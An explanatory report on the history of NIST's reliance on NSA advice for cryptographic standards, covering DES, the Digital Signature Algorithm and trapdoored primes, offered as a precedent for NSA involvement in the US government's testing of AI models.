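# NIST, the NSA and cryptographic standards as a precedent for government AI testing

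## What NIST, the NSA and the US centre for testing AI models do

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Commerce Department. Among other things, it sets the encryption standards for civilian federal agencies, and much of the rest of the world uses them too. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US defence agency that intercepts foreign communications and breaks the codes that protect them. NIST has relied on the NSA's advice about cryptography for fifty years.

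A bank in Frankfurt might encrypt its payments with an algorithm from NIST's list. The NSA may have advised NIST on that algorithm, and US law also allows the NSA to collect the communications of foreign organisations for intelligence purposes. The bank has to decide whether to use the algorithm, and the broader question is whether a civilian standards body can rely on an intelligence agency's expertise and still keep the trust of the people that agency spies on. From 2006 to 2014, NIST recommended a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that the NSA had promoted and that very probably contained a backdoor.

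The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. NIST houses the US government's centre for testing the most capable AI models. Since June 2026, the NSA has held the deciding role in part of that testing under Executive Order 14409.

### Ciphers, keys and random numbers

A cipher is a method, or algorithm, that uses a secret number called a key to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Cryptographers prefer to publish the algorithm and keep only the key secret, so that outsiders can look for weaknesses before anyone depends on the cipher. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) gives the usual test of a strong system, which is that an attacker can do no better than try every possible key (exhaustive key search, or brute force).

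A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of searching through them. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would try every 56-bit key in a little over two years and every 64-bit key in about 585 years. An agency with a thousand such machines would need 20 hours for the 56-bit keys and seven months for the 64-bit keys. People fight over key lengths because eight extra bits add almost no work for the user but multiply the attacker's work by 256.

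Most bulk encryption uses a symmetric cipher, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. The best-known example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Two parties who have never met, such as a shop and a new customer, need a way to agree on a key even if others can tap the line between them. Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle solved this problem in 1976 with public-key encryption. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second, private key, which alone can decrypt it. This relies on calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, such as multiplying two huge prime numbers. Public-key methods are slow, so two computers typically use them only to agree on a key and then switch to a symmetric cipher. Methods based on elliptic curves, a family of equations that cryptographers took up in the 1980s, give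 the same protection as older public-key methods with much shorter keys.

All of this fails if an attacker can guess the keys. Physical processes produce true randomness, but too slowly to supply all the keys the internet needs. Software therefore uses a random number generator, which starts from a short random "seed" and stretches it into a long sequence that looks random. The stretching is a fixed calculation, so anyone who learns the generator's internal state can work out everything it will produce next. Suppose a product uses 128-bit keys, which have too many possible values to search by brute force, but its generator can start from only a million seeds. An attacker can then find the key by trying each seed, without breaking the cipher.

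A backdoor is a deliberately hidden weakness that lets anyone who knows a secret defeat the protection. Kostyuk and Landau compare it to a key under a doormat. A random number generator is a good place to put one because its output can look perfectly random to anyone without the secret, and a single weak generator exposes every key made with it.

### NIST's standards and who uses them

NIST is a non-regulatory agency and cannot fine a company for bad encryption. It publishes its cryptographic standards in two main forms. A Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) covers basic components, such as ciphers and digital signatures. NIST drafts it, takes public comment and announces it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and the Secretary of Commerce has to approve it. NIST issues a Special Publication (SP) on its own authority and announces it on its website, often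 after a shorter process. NIST (2016) lists random number generators among the things it specifies in SPs, so Dual_EC_DRBG came out under the less formal procedure, even though every key in a product may depend on the product's random number generator.

These documents mainly bind civilian federal agencies. They don't apply to "national security systems", which include classified networks and equipment critical to military or intelligence work. According to NIST's *FIPS General Information*, each FIPS has a section that states whether it is mandatory, and agency heads can no longer waive a mandatory one. NIST's *Compliance FAQs* extend the obligation to companies with government contracts and to state agencies that run federal programmes such as Medicaid and unemployment insurance. SPs are formally recommendations, although NIST's 2016 account also mentions federal agencies that have to use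 them.

Nobody requires the Frankfurt bank to use NIST's standards. It uses them because two computers can exchange encrypted messages only if both run the same algorithm. Internet traffic crosses borders between countries that have no particular reason to trust each other, so they need a common choice, and NIST's is usually available first. US suppliers build NIST's algorithms into products for federal customers and sell the same products abroad. International bodies then adopt the algorithms in their own standards. AES, for instance, is part of an international (ISO) encryption standard and is the preferred cipher for Wi-Fi. Any software that implements version 1.2 of TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, has to support it. Adoption is also easier because NIST gives its documents away and prefers algorithms that carry no patent royalties.

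Kostyuk and Landau call NIST the de facto international source of cryptographic standards. They attribute this partly to its reputation in industry as an "honest broker" that favours no company or country. Foreign users can't vote in US elections or sue NIST to make it do better, so they rely heavily on that reputation where a federal agency can rely on law. A connection with the NSA puts that reputation at risk.

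### The NSA's dual mission

The NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* page describes the agency's two jobs. One is foreign signals intelligence, which means collecting other people's communications. The other is cybersecurity, which includes producing the codes that secure American weapons systems. After the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked the agency's documents in 2013, an NSA speaker complained to an audience that most people think only of spying, which was "only half of our work". The NSA says it may spy only on international terrorists and "foreign powers, organizations, or persons", a category broad enough to include nearly every user of a NIST standard outside the United States.

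When each army had its own cipher machines, the two jobs seldom conflicted, because breaking a Soviet cipher didn't weaken an American one. Today both sides buy the same phones, routers and software. Suppose the NSA discovers a flaw in a router that a foreign ministry uses. If the agency keeps quiet, it can read the ministry's traffic. But a hospital in Ohio and a US Treasury office use the same router, and a criminal gang or a rival intelligence service may later find the flaw. If the NSA tells the manufacturer, the patch can't be limited to American routers, so it will close the hole for the ministry too.

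The NSA is responsible for both sides of that dilemma. In 2016, one of its directorates worked partly on finding software flaws and the other partly on exploiting them (Lyngaas, 2016). A panel that President Obama set up after the Snowden leaks doubted that the protective side would get a fair hearing. The panel wrote that offensive staff who have found a way into a system "may be reluctant to have a patch that blocks their own access" (quoted by the blog emptywheel). It wanted to move the protective arm out of the agency, as ProPublica's *Presidential Panel to NSA* reported, but the NSA still has both jobs.

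The government has a procedure for individual flaws, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several departments decide whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw for use. The NSA acts as its secretariat and keeps the records, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended the process in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*. He argued that withholding every flaw would be irresponsible, but that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament" because rivals would keep hoarding theirs. The NSA does not always argue for secrecy. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that some flaws were so dangerous that the agency's own hackers wanted to disclose them.

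That procedure deals with flaws that somebody has already found. An adviser on a standard has influence much earlier, while the design can still change, and can remove a weakness, overlook one or put one in. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of these happened.

The NSA has a serious reason to avoid weak standards, because it approves a subset of NIST's algorithms for protecting classified information, up to Top Secret, and a weak cipher on that list would put the government's own secrets at risk. This is evidence that the approved algorithms are sound, but it is little evidence about the others. It is also weaker evidence against a backdoor than against an ordinary flaw, since an agency that believes it alone can use the backdoor may see no danger to American users.

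### The legal duty to consult

NIST doesn't keep its distance from the NSA partly because the law doesn't allow it to. Congress made NIST responsible for civilian computer security standards in a 1987 law. It set out the current arrangement in the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, which it updated in 2014 with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (both are known as FISMA). Under the U.S. Code's *Computer standards program* section, NIST develops security standards for all federal systems except national security systems. In doing so, it "shall" consult other agencies, and the section names the NSA, the Departments of Defense and Energy, the White House budget office and a few others.

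Consultation is meant to improve security, keep agencies from duplicating work, and make civilian standards complement those for national security systems, all of which are sensible enough aims. NIST must also coordinate with the NSA on the guidelines for deciding which systems count as national security systems and therefore fall outside NIST's authority. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code requires the advisory board that reviews NIST's proposed security standards to include at least one member from the NSA.

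The section requires NIST to consult the NSA but does not oblige it to take the NSA's advice. NIST must also give the public a chance to comment on its drafts.

NIST and the NSA work together much more closely than the law requires. According to NIST's 2016 account, a memorandum of understanding governs the relationship, and technical staff from the two agencies meet every month. NSA employees may co-write NIST publications, comment on drafts or submit their own algorithms. NIST promises to disclose when the NSA designed an algorithm, though the law forbids it to name some NSA staff. It concedes "the possibility for tension" between its mission of spreading strong cryptography and the missions of law enforcement and national security agencies, but says it makes its own decisions.

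The law leaves NIST free to reject the NSA's advice, but an agency with too few cryptographers can't reliably tell when it should. NIST reported in 2014 that its main outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), accepted that NIST may seek the NSA's advice on cryptography but wanted the agency to be able to assess that advice and "reject it when warranted".

### CAISI, and how an evaluation differs from a standard

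The government's AI testing centre is best known as CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* and uses "SI" for what NIST used to call AI. The centre is part of NIST and, like the rest of NIST, cannot compel anyone. It signs voluntary agreements with developers. Those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, provide for tests before a model's release. The centre also leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and the SSTI newsletter lists cybersecurity and biosecurity among the centre's priorities. Transformer's mid-2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the developers nor the rest of the government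 had any legal duty to act on the centre's findings.

CAISI both writes guidance and evaluates products, but only the guidance resembles NIST's work on ciphers. A standard is a general specification that anyone can build to, whereas an evaluation tests one particular product. A NIST listing includes both a draft Special Publication on measuring "uplift" (the extra ability that an AI system gives its users), open for comment until February 2027, and evaluations of individual models such as GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

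If a cryptographic standard has a hidden weakness, every product that follows it faithfully has the weakness too. A bad evaluation of an AI model leaves the model unchanged but misleads anyone who relies on the result, such as a ministry deciding whether to buy the model.

They also differ in what an outsider can check. NIST publishes a cipher in full, including its constants, and researchers anywhere can attack it for years. The leading US AI developers generally keep their models' inner workings secret, and evaluators often have good reason to hide the test questions, because a developer who has them can train a model to pass. The bank in Frankfurt can hire a cryptographer to go through AES line by line, but it has no similar way to check a test result when both the test and the model are secret.

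## The Data Encryption Standard, 1973–1998

NIST first turned to the NSA because it needed a cipher. A 1965 law had given the National Bureau of Standards (NBS, NIST's name until 1988) the job of setting standards for federal computers. Those computers held more and more personal data about citizens, and NBS wanted one cipher that every agency could use for unclassified information. Hardly anyone outside the military and the intelligence agencies knew how to design one. NBS decided to invite designs from the public and asked the NSA to evaluate them. Two NBS employees, Smid and Branstad, recalled in *The Data Encryption Standard* (1988) that the NSA was to provide a cipher itself if no one submitted a design.

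The first invitation, in May 1973, drew few replies. IBM submitted a cipher after the second, in August 1974. The company already had a commercial reason to work on encryption. A thief who tapped the line between a cash machine and the bank's computer could record the message authorising a payment and replay it until the machine was empty. When Lloyds Bank asked IBM about this problem in 1971, IBM offered it Lucifer, one of a family of ciphers by its researcher Horst Feistel. A team under Walter Tuchman then reworked Lucifer for general use, and IBM submitted that version.

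The NSA evaluated this entry after helping to shape it. The agency had found the early submissions disappointing and had started on its own cipher when one of its officials heard about Tuchman's project. It gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him on the design. Thomas Johnson, an NSA historian, described this in *American Cryptology during the Cold War*, a Top Secret history for readers inside the government. The National Security Archive, a private research group, got the NSA to release a censored version. In its announcement, *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008), the group praised Johnson for being as frank about the agency's failures as about its successes.

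NBS published IBM's cipher for comment in March 1975 and issued it in January 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). By then two features had made outsiders suspicious. The key had only 56 bits, although one version of Lucifer had used 128, and critics feared that the NSA had wanted a key short enough to find by brute force. The cipher also relied on eight tables of numbers, called S-boxes. IBM would not fully explain how it had chosen the numbers, and critics feared that the tables hid a "trap door", then the usual word for a backdoor.

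### The 56-bit key

In October 1975 Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, wrote to NBS on behalf of himself and Whitfield Diffie, a year before their work on public-key encryption. Hellman thought DES was probably safe from commercial rivals but that it "may be extremely vulnerable to attack by an intelligence organization". He described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, and estimated that it would cost about $20 million.

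At that rate, 10¹² keys a second, the machine would try every 56-bit key in 20 hours, and on average it would hit the right one after ten. Other key lengths would change the time for a full search as follows:

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | under 5 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 hours |
| 57 bits | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 40 hours |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |
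| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10 billion billion years |

Diffie and Hellman (1977) worked out the design in detail in *Special Feature Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*. They estimated that finding each key would cost about $5,000 and expected this to fall to about $50 within ten years as chips improved, according to the cr.yp.to blog's *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (2022). A $20 million machine that finds a key every ten hours for five years will find about 4,400 keys at a little over $4,500 each, which is close to their $5,000 estimate.

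The NSA disputed these numbers. It estimated that the attack Hellman expected to take a day would take "something like 91 years". NBS officials said that a search on their existing machines would take 17,000 years, which implies a rate of about 130,000 keys a second. That estimate was fair for the computers NBS owned, but Hellman was worried about a machine built for the purpose.

NBS held a workshop on the question in August 1976. Most participants thought that such a machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then need six months to ten years to try every key. An intelligence agency could clearly afford it, so the argument was mainly about speed. A machine that takes ten years to find one key is nearly useless. But chips were getting faster every year, so a design that was too slow in 1976 might become practical well before banks and government offices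 had replaced their equipment.

A longer key would have been the obvious remedy, and Diffie and Hellman proposed an inexpensive way to provide one. Some government contractors objected that it might delay the chips by a year or two. According to Smid and Branstad, the users and vendors agreed that the key "could have been longer at little additional cost", but considered 56 bits good enough for the next 10 to 15 years. They also worried that the government might not let them export products with a different key length. NBS kept the key at 56 bits and promised to review the standard every five years.

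The critics did not know how IBM and the NSA had arrived at a 56-bit key. According to Johnson, NSA officials had disagreed about whether to help NBS at all. One camp argued that protecting American communications mattered more than reading foreign ones. Censors removed the other camp's argument. Once the agency had decided to help, its officials discussed how to limit the damage to their codebreaking. A single dominant standard appealed to them partly because it might drive out competing ciphers and leave the NSA with fewer to worry about. They also asked whether a public cipher could resist everything except a massive brute force attack, yet be "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature" by someone with very expensive equipment.

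The NSA then helped IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except brute force. At the same time, it tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides compromised on 56.

Diffie and Hellman, who knew nothing of this bargaining, had discussed the same two key lengths. They wrote that eight more bits, as IBM first proposed, would "appear to outstrip even the intelligence agencies' budgets", while eight fewer, as the NSA requested, would expose DES to "almost any reasonable sized organization". As long as chips stayed expensive, only a very rich attacker could break the compromise cipher.

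Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who writes the cr.yp.to blog, calls this a policy of sabotage. He is a committed critic who announced a lawsuit against the US government in the same post, and the phrase "weak enough" comes from a question that Johnson says officials asked, not from an order. Johnson also wrote roughly two decades after the events, but he was writing for colleagues with security clearances and had no obvious reason to make the agency look worse than it was. The request for 48 bits is also hard to explain as a protective measure, because the users thought even a key longer than 56 bits would have cost them little.

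DES became the standard cipher of American banking. By 1988 it protected an interbank payment system that carried $1.5 trillion a week. NBS renewed the standard in 1983 and 1988, and NIST renewed it again in 1993. The cost of searching for a key fell over this period, much as Diffie and Hellman had predicted. In 1997 the cryptographer Mike Wiener estimated that a $1 million machine could find a key every 35 minutes.

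That same year a project called DESCHALL broke a DES message using ordinary computers that volunteers contributed over the internet. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, told a congressional hearing that this had taken 78,000 computers 96 days, and concluded that "There is no brute force solution for law enforcement". But Crowell's figures described an inefficient method, since office computers are much worse at testing keys than chips made only for that purpose, which Wiener had designed.

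In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that such a machine was practical by building one that found a DES key in 56 hours. *New Comparative Study Between DES, 3DES and AES within Nine Factors* (2010) gives the cost as less than $250,000 and the time to decode a message as less than a week. To test half of all the keys in a week, a machine has to try about 60 billion a second. The machine Hellman had imagined in 1975 was much faster, but the foundation paid about an eightieth of his price, even before allowing for inflation.

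The machine came 21 years after DES became a standard in 1977, and users had asked for only 10 to 15 years of protection, so it doesn't prove that 56 bits were too few at the time. There is also no public evidence of whether the NSA built its own machine in the 1970s. The bigger failure was that DES stayed in service for so long after its security margin had gone. It remained an official standard until 2005, although NIST had already issued the Advanced Encryption Standard to replace it.

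### The S-boxes and the secret attack

DES encrypts a message in blocks of 64 bits. It splits each block into two halves and scrambles them in 16 rounds. In each round, the cipher expands one half to 48 bits and XORs it with 48 bits of the key. XOR (written ⊕) gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The result goes through the eight S-boxes, and the cipher shuffles their output and XORs it with the other half of the block.

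An S-box is a lookup table that replaces six bits with four. Everything else in DES is linear, so without the S-boxes each bit of the encrypted message would be a sum of message bits and key bits. An attacker with one message and its encrypted version could then find the key by solving simultaneous equations. The strength of the cipher therefore depends on the numbers in the tables, and whoever picks those numbers could try to hide a weakness in them.

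NBS had published the cipher's tables, called S-boxes, but not the rules used to design them. In September 1976 it held a second workshop, on the mathematics of the cipher, and recorded that participants discussed the "non-random structure of the S-boxes" as a possible weakness. Hellman and several colleagues had already worked out some of the rules from the tables, but could not tell whether those rules strengthened or weakened the cipher.

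IBM's explanation did not ease the suspicion. Its representatives said that the NSA's tests had revealed sensitive information, which the agency had asked them not to discuss in public. Alan Konheim, one of IBM's designers, later added to the suspicion by recalling that the company had sent its S-boxes to Washington and that they "came back and were all different".

The explanation began to emerge around 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker needs to get the target's machine to encrypt messages of the attacker's choosing, and sends them in pairs that differ in a few known bits. Suppose that *a* and *b* are the parts of two such messages that enter a round, and *k* is the unknown key material. The cipher turns them into *a* ⊕ *k* and *b* ⊕ *k*. The attacker knows neither value but does know the difference between them, because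 the key cancels out:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker therefore knows exactly how the two inputs to an S-box differ, and next guesses how the outputs will differ. For any given input difference, the 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs. If all 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would occur for two of the 32 pairs, and the attacker would learn very little. In real S-boxes, some output differences are more common than others. In the first S-box of DES, the input difference 110100 leads to the output difference 0010 for eight of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who guesses 0010 will be right a quarter of the time.

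The attacker can chain such guesses together to predict how a difference will pass through the cipher from round to round. Nearly every pair of messages will break the predicted pattern somewhere. But when the two encrypted messages differ in the predicted way, the attacker can infer which values probably went into the S-boxes and use them to deduce bits of the key.

Biham and Shamir's attack used a pattern that involves three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and none in the rounds between. The pattern survives two rounds with a probability of 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. It has to survive 12 rounds, or six of these two-round steps in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 234⁶, or about 1 in 160 trillion. The attack needs roughly 160 trillion chosen messages.

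This attack takes about 1/450 as many encryptions as brute force. But the target's machine has to do the encrypting, whereas a brute-force search can run on the attacker's own machines. The fastest DES chips that Smid and Branstad listed in 1988 handled 45 million bits a second. One of them would have needed about seven years to encrypt the attacker's messages, all under the same key, so brute force was still the easier way to break DES. Similar techniques worked far better against other ciphers, including FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

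DES's resistance to differential cryptanalysis was deliberate. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, disclosed that IBM's designers had known about the technique by 1974. They called it the "T attack" and chose the S-boxes to resist it. One of their rules was that no more than eight of the 32 pairs could share an output difference, and the example from the first S-box is exactly at that limit. Another was that if two inputs differed in a single bit, the outputs had to differ in at least two. This made a small difference spread into more S-boxes in the neighbouring rounds, and each extra S-box lowered the attacker's chance of success.

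Don Coppersmith helped design the S-boxes and admitted to "strong opinions" about DES, but readers can check his account. The S-box tables had been public since 1975, so anyone could compare them with the design rules once IBM published them. Biham and Shamir had also measured the strength of DES before the rules were published.

IBM had kept quiet because the attack worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith wrote that after discussions with the NSA, the company decided not to publish the design rules, because doing so would have revealed the attack and ended the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography. Explaining the rules would have reassured DES users, but it would also have taught foreign governments to build ciphers that the NSA could not break.

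It is less clear who deserves credit for the S-boxes. Johnson says that the NSA helped to strengthen them. Tuchman told an interviewer that IBM had developed the algorithm on its own and that "The NSA did not dictate a single wire!" His claim is hard to reconcile with Johnson's account, or with Konheim's. The design also left a gap. In the early 1990s the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui devised another attack, linear cryptanalysis, and Coppersmith could not remember any design rule that fully addressed it. Either the designers and their advisers had not known about the attack, or someone had known and withheld it. The gap mattered little in practice, because Matsui's attack was harder to carry out than a key search.

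### The Senate inquiry of 1978

Congress had looked into the suspicions long before any of this came out. In late 1977 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the NSA, began a classified study based on interviews with the NSA, NBS, IBM and others. The committee also examined complaints that the NSA was trying to restrain academic research on codes. It made only a short version of the study public, the *Unclassified Summary* (1978).

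The committee found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had indirectly assisted with the S-boxes. It nevertheless concluded that the agency "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way", because IBM invented the cipher and made all the relevant decisions. The committee said it could not settle the scientific argument about how long a key search would take, but reported that the great majority of the scientists it consulted considered DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years. It also noted that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds.

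The committee's finding on the S-boxes has held up well. Its finding on the key was accurate but omitted the most important facts. The committee wrote that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", which sounds like technical reassurance from an expert. The committee's summary left out the NSA's request for 48 bits and its officials' discussions of how to keep the cipher breakable by an expensive attack. It is not publicly known whether the classified version included them. A year later the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, called the allegation that the agency had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false".

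The NSA's recommendation of DES to the Federal Reserve, like its approval of some algorithms for classified information, is evidence against a hidden flaw. It is much weaker evidence that the key was long enough, because the NSA could sensibly have recommended a cipher that it expected only the richest governments, or perhaps only the NSA itself, to be able to break.

Outsiders in 1978 therefore had the same official assurances about the change to the S-boxes, which had made DES stronger, and the shorter key, which had made it weaker. Simple arithmetic was enough to judge the key length, and the critics who did so were right to worry. Outsiders could not judge the S-boxes, however, because the people who knew the relevant attack had agreed to keep it secret. The worst suspicions about the S-boxes were wrong, but this became clear only in the early 1990s, and the NSA did not release the relevant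 parts of Johnson's history until 2008 to 2013, in stages.

Even then, outsiders struggled to tell how much the agency knew. The cryptographer Matt Blaze wrote in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?* (2008) that researchers still wondered whether the NSA was only slightly ahead of them or could break every public cipher. They had little evidence beyond scattered technical clues such as the S-boxes, and these did not all support the same conclusion.

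## From the Clipper chip to an open competition, 1987–2001

NBS had chosen to ask the NSA for help with DES. In September 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA formal authority over civilian computer security through the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), usually called NSDD-145. The directive covered both classified systems and government systems with "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security. The White House reasoned that a foreign spy could combine many harmless-looking facts into a secret.

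The directive made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of all these systems, with the power to "review and approve all standards". NBS could still issue computer security standards, but only those a steering group approved. The president's national security adviser chaired the group, and its members included the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence. The Commerce Department, to which NBS belonged, had no seat on the group.

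The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, at first called the directive "a positive step" in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). But some members of Congress thought the president was making policy that Congress should make, and others distrusted the NSA's secrecy. *New NIST/NSA Revelations* (Banisar, 1993) quotes a House report on the agency's "natural tendency to restrict and even deny access to information". According to the House report, many civilian officials and people in industry thought this tendency disqualified the NSA from running civilian security.

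The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave the job back to NBS, which became NIST the next year. NIST was to draw on the NSA's "technical advice and assistance" where appropriate. The president could still reject or change a standard, but could not delegate that power and had to notify two congressional committees after using it.

### The 1989 memorandum

The act did not explain what "advice and assistance" meant in practice, and the two agencies settled that themselves. In March 1989 the NSA's director, William Studeman, and NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, signed a memorandum of understanding, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989) reported. The memorandum set up a six-person Technical Working Group, with three members from each agency. The group had to check that any new technique for protecting sensitive information was consistent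 with national security before NIST told the public about it.

If NIST and the NSA could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce. From there it could go to the president through the National Security Council. NIST could not act on the matter in the meantime, so the NSA could delay a standard by objecting to it.

The GAO was much less happy with this arrangement than with Reagan's directive. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum of Understanding*, Socolar (1989) told a House subcommittee on the GAO's behalf that NIST seemed to have given the NSA "more than the consultative role envisioned in the act". The law required the president to tell Congress if he rejected a standard. But under the memorandum, the NSA could ask the president to stop a standard before NIST had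 issued it, and Congress might never hear about the request.

NIST answered that the group would review only proposed research in new areas and had no power to approve standards. Socolar replied that even this limited review would let the NSA delay projects that NIST thought worthwhile. He also acknowledged that the wording might not matter much if the Secretary of Commerce used the department's legal authority firmly.

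Kostyuk and Landau found that, in practice, the NSA's members overrode NIST's in several disputes, including those over digital signatures and the Clipper chip. An appeal was unlikely to help NIST, because the Defense Department would probably beat the Commerce Department in any argument about national security. The NSA had also filled a post meant for its protective side with someone from signals intelligence, and NIST had few people who could argue with the NSA about cryptography. Kammer, whose parents had both worked for the NSA, was "deeply concerned" about the interests of national security and law enforcement.

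In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, wrote in *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* that events since the act had "not convincingly demonstrated NIST's leadership". OTA's main evidence was two standards that NIST approved that year, one for signatures and one for encryption.

### The Digital Signature Algorithm

A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. By the late 1980s, companies were already using a method called RSA, after its inventors Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. RSA can also encrypt, so a federal RSA standard for signatures would also have spread strong encryption.

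NIST had first asked for public-key algorithms in 1982. In the working group, NIST's members wanted RSA and the NSA's opposed it. In July 1990 the NIST members complained to their director that, after 18 meetings in 13 months, more discussion would achieve little. Another NIST memo that October discussed what to do about patents "if we ever get our NSA problem settled". By then the NSA had presented its own algorithm in a classified document. It explained its reasons in a second paper, which was so secret that even NIST officials with the right clearance had to go to the NSA to read it. Kammer eventually sided with the NSA.

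In August 1991 NIST proposed the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) without mentioning that the NSA had designed it. It admitted the NSA's role only after Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, sued it for withholding documents. Banisar circulated the group's account of the released memos, in which the group concluded that the NSA had "dominated" the process. The group had a stake in the lawsuit and the memos were heavily censored, but the complaints in them are in NIST's own words.

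Unlike RSA, DSA could not encrypt. Lynn McNulty, a NIST official who had signed the July complaint, later told Congress that NIST had wanted something that did signatures "and nothing else" very well. That was a reasonable engineering aim, but it was also what the NSA needed. NIST did not always give way on the details. In a written defence of the standard, archived by the PRIVACY Forum, an online digest, the NSA said it preferred "centralized trusted centers" but had modified the design because NIST wanted a more decentralised system.

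DSA works with a large prime number *p*, a smaller prime *q* that divides *p* − 1, and a number *g*. These can be the same for everyone. Each user picks a secret number *x* and publishes

*y* = *gˣ* mod *p*

which is the remainder after dividing *gˣ* by *p*. Take *p* = 23, *q* = 11, *g* = 2 and a private key *x* = 7. Since 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, the public key is 13. To forge signatures, an attacker has to work back from 13 to 7, which is called finding a discrete logarithm. This is easy with small numbers and gets much harder as *p* grows.

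NIST's draft used a 512-bit prime, much longer than the 56-bit key of DES, but an attacker does not have to try every *x*. The number field sieve, the best method for large primes, is far quicker. Most of its computation depends only on the prime, and once that is done, breaking each individual key takes comparatively little computation. Critics therefore objected both to the prime's size and to the suggestion that many users might share a single prime, because one long computation would then expose all of them. The final standard of 1994 allowed primes of up to 1,024 bits.

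### Trapdoored primes

Another objection was that whoever supplied a shared prime might have built a weakness into it. The number field sieve is much faster for primes with a certain special form. In 1991 Arjen Lenstra described a way to construct such a prime, and in 1992 Daniel Gordon described a more general method that tried to hide the special form. A panel at the cryptography conference Eurocrypt debated the danger that year, and most panellists thought that a designer would struggle to make a useful trapdoor that nobody could detect.

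Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, showed that by then a designer could do it. They used Gordon's method to build a 1,024-bit prime, and they worked backwards. They first picked a polynomial *f* of degree six with small coefficients, beginning 1155*x*⁶ + 1090*x*⁵. They then picked a second polynomial, *g*₁*x* + *g*₀, in which both coefficients have 51 digits, and calculated the prime from the two:

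*p* = |*g*₁⁶ · *f*(−*g*₀/*g*₁)|

They repeated this with different numbers until *p* was prime and *p* − 1 had a 160-bit prime factor, as DSA requires. The search took 12 hours of work for one processor core. The resulting prime looks like any other of its size, and the two polynomials are the trapdoor.

The sieve goes through pairs of integers, calculates two larger numbers from each pair, and looks for cases in which both are products of fairly small primes. Each such case gives one equation about logarithms, and with enough equations a computer can solve for all the logarithms. The polynomials help because smaller numbers are more likely to factor in this way, and someone who knows *f* can work with much smaller numbers than someone who knows only *p*. An outsider could look for the trapdoor by testing possible choices of *f*, but there are more than 2⁸⁰ of them, and testing them all would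 take longer than attacking the key directly.

Fried and colleagues spent about a month collecting equations, on roughly 3,000 cores, and another month solving a system with 28 million unknowns. After that they could find any individual logarithm in 80 minutes. As a demonstration they used the first 308 digits of π in place of a public key and found the matching exponent. They also compared the cost with that of other primes, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year:

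| Prime | Computing time |
|---|---|
| 768 bits, no trapdoor | about 5,000 core-years (another team, 2016) |
| 1,024 bits, trapdoor | about 400 core-years |
| 2,048 bits, trapdoor | about 6.4 billion core-years (estimate) |

By one estimate, an attacker would need special hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars to attack a 1,024-bit prime without a trapdoor. A trapdoor makes the attack feasible for a university, not just a rich government. At 2,048 bits, a trapdoor still makes the attack much easier than it should be, but probably not easy enough for anyone to carry out soon.

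None of this is evidence that the NSA or anyone else has planted such a prime. Fried and colleagues checked more than two million primes in real use and found only a few with the special form, all undisguised, but their search could not have found a well-hidden one. The 1992 panellists had some excuse, since the special form was hard to hide in 512-bit primes with the sieve as people then understood it. But improvements in computers and algorithms were foreseeable, and Fried and colleagues think it was a mistake to dismiss the risk.

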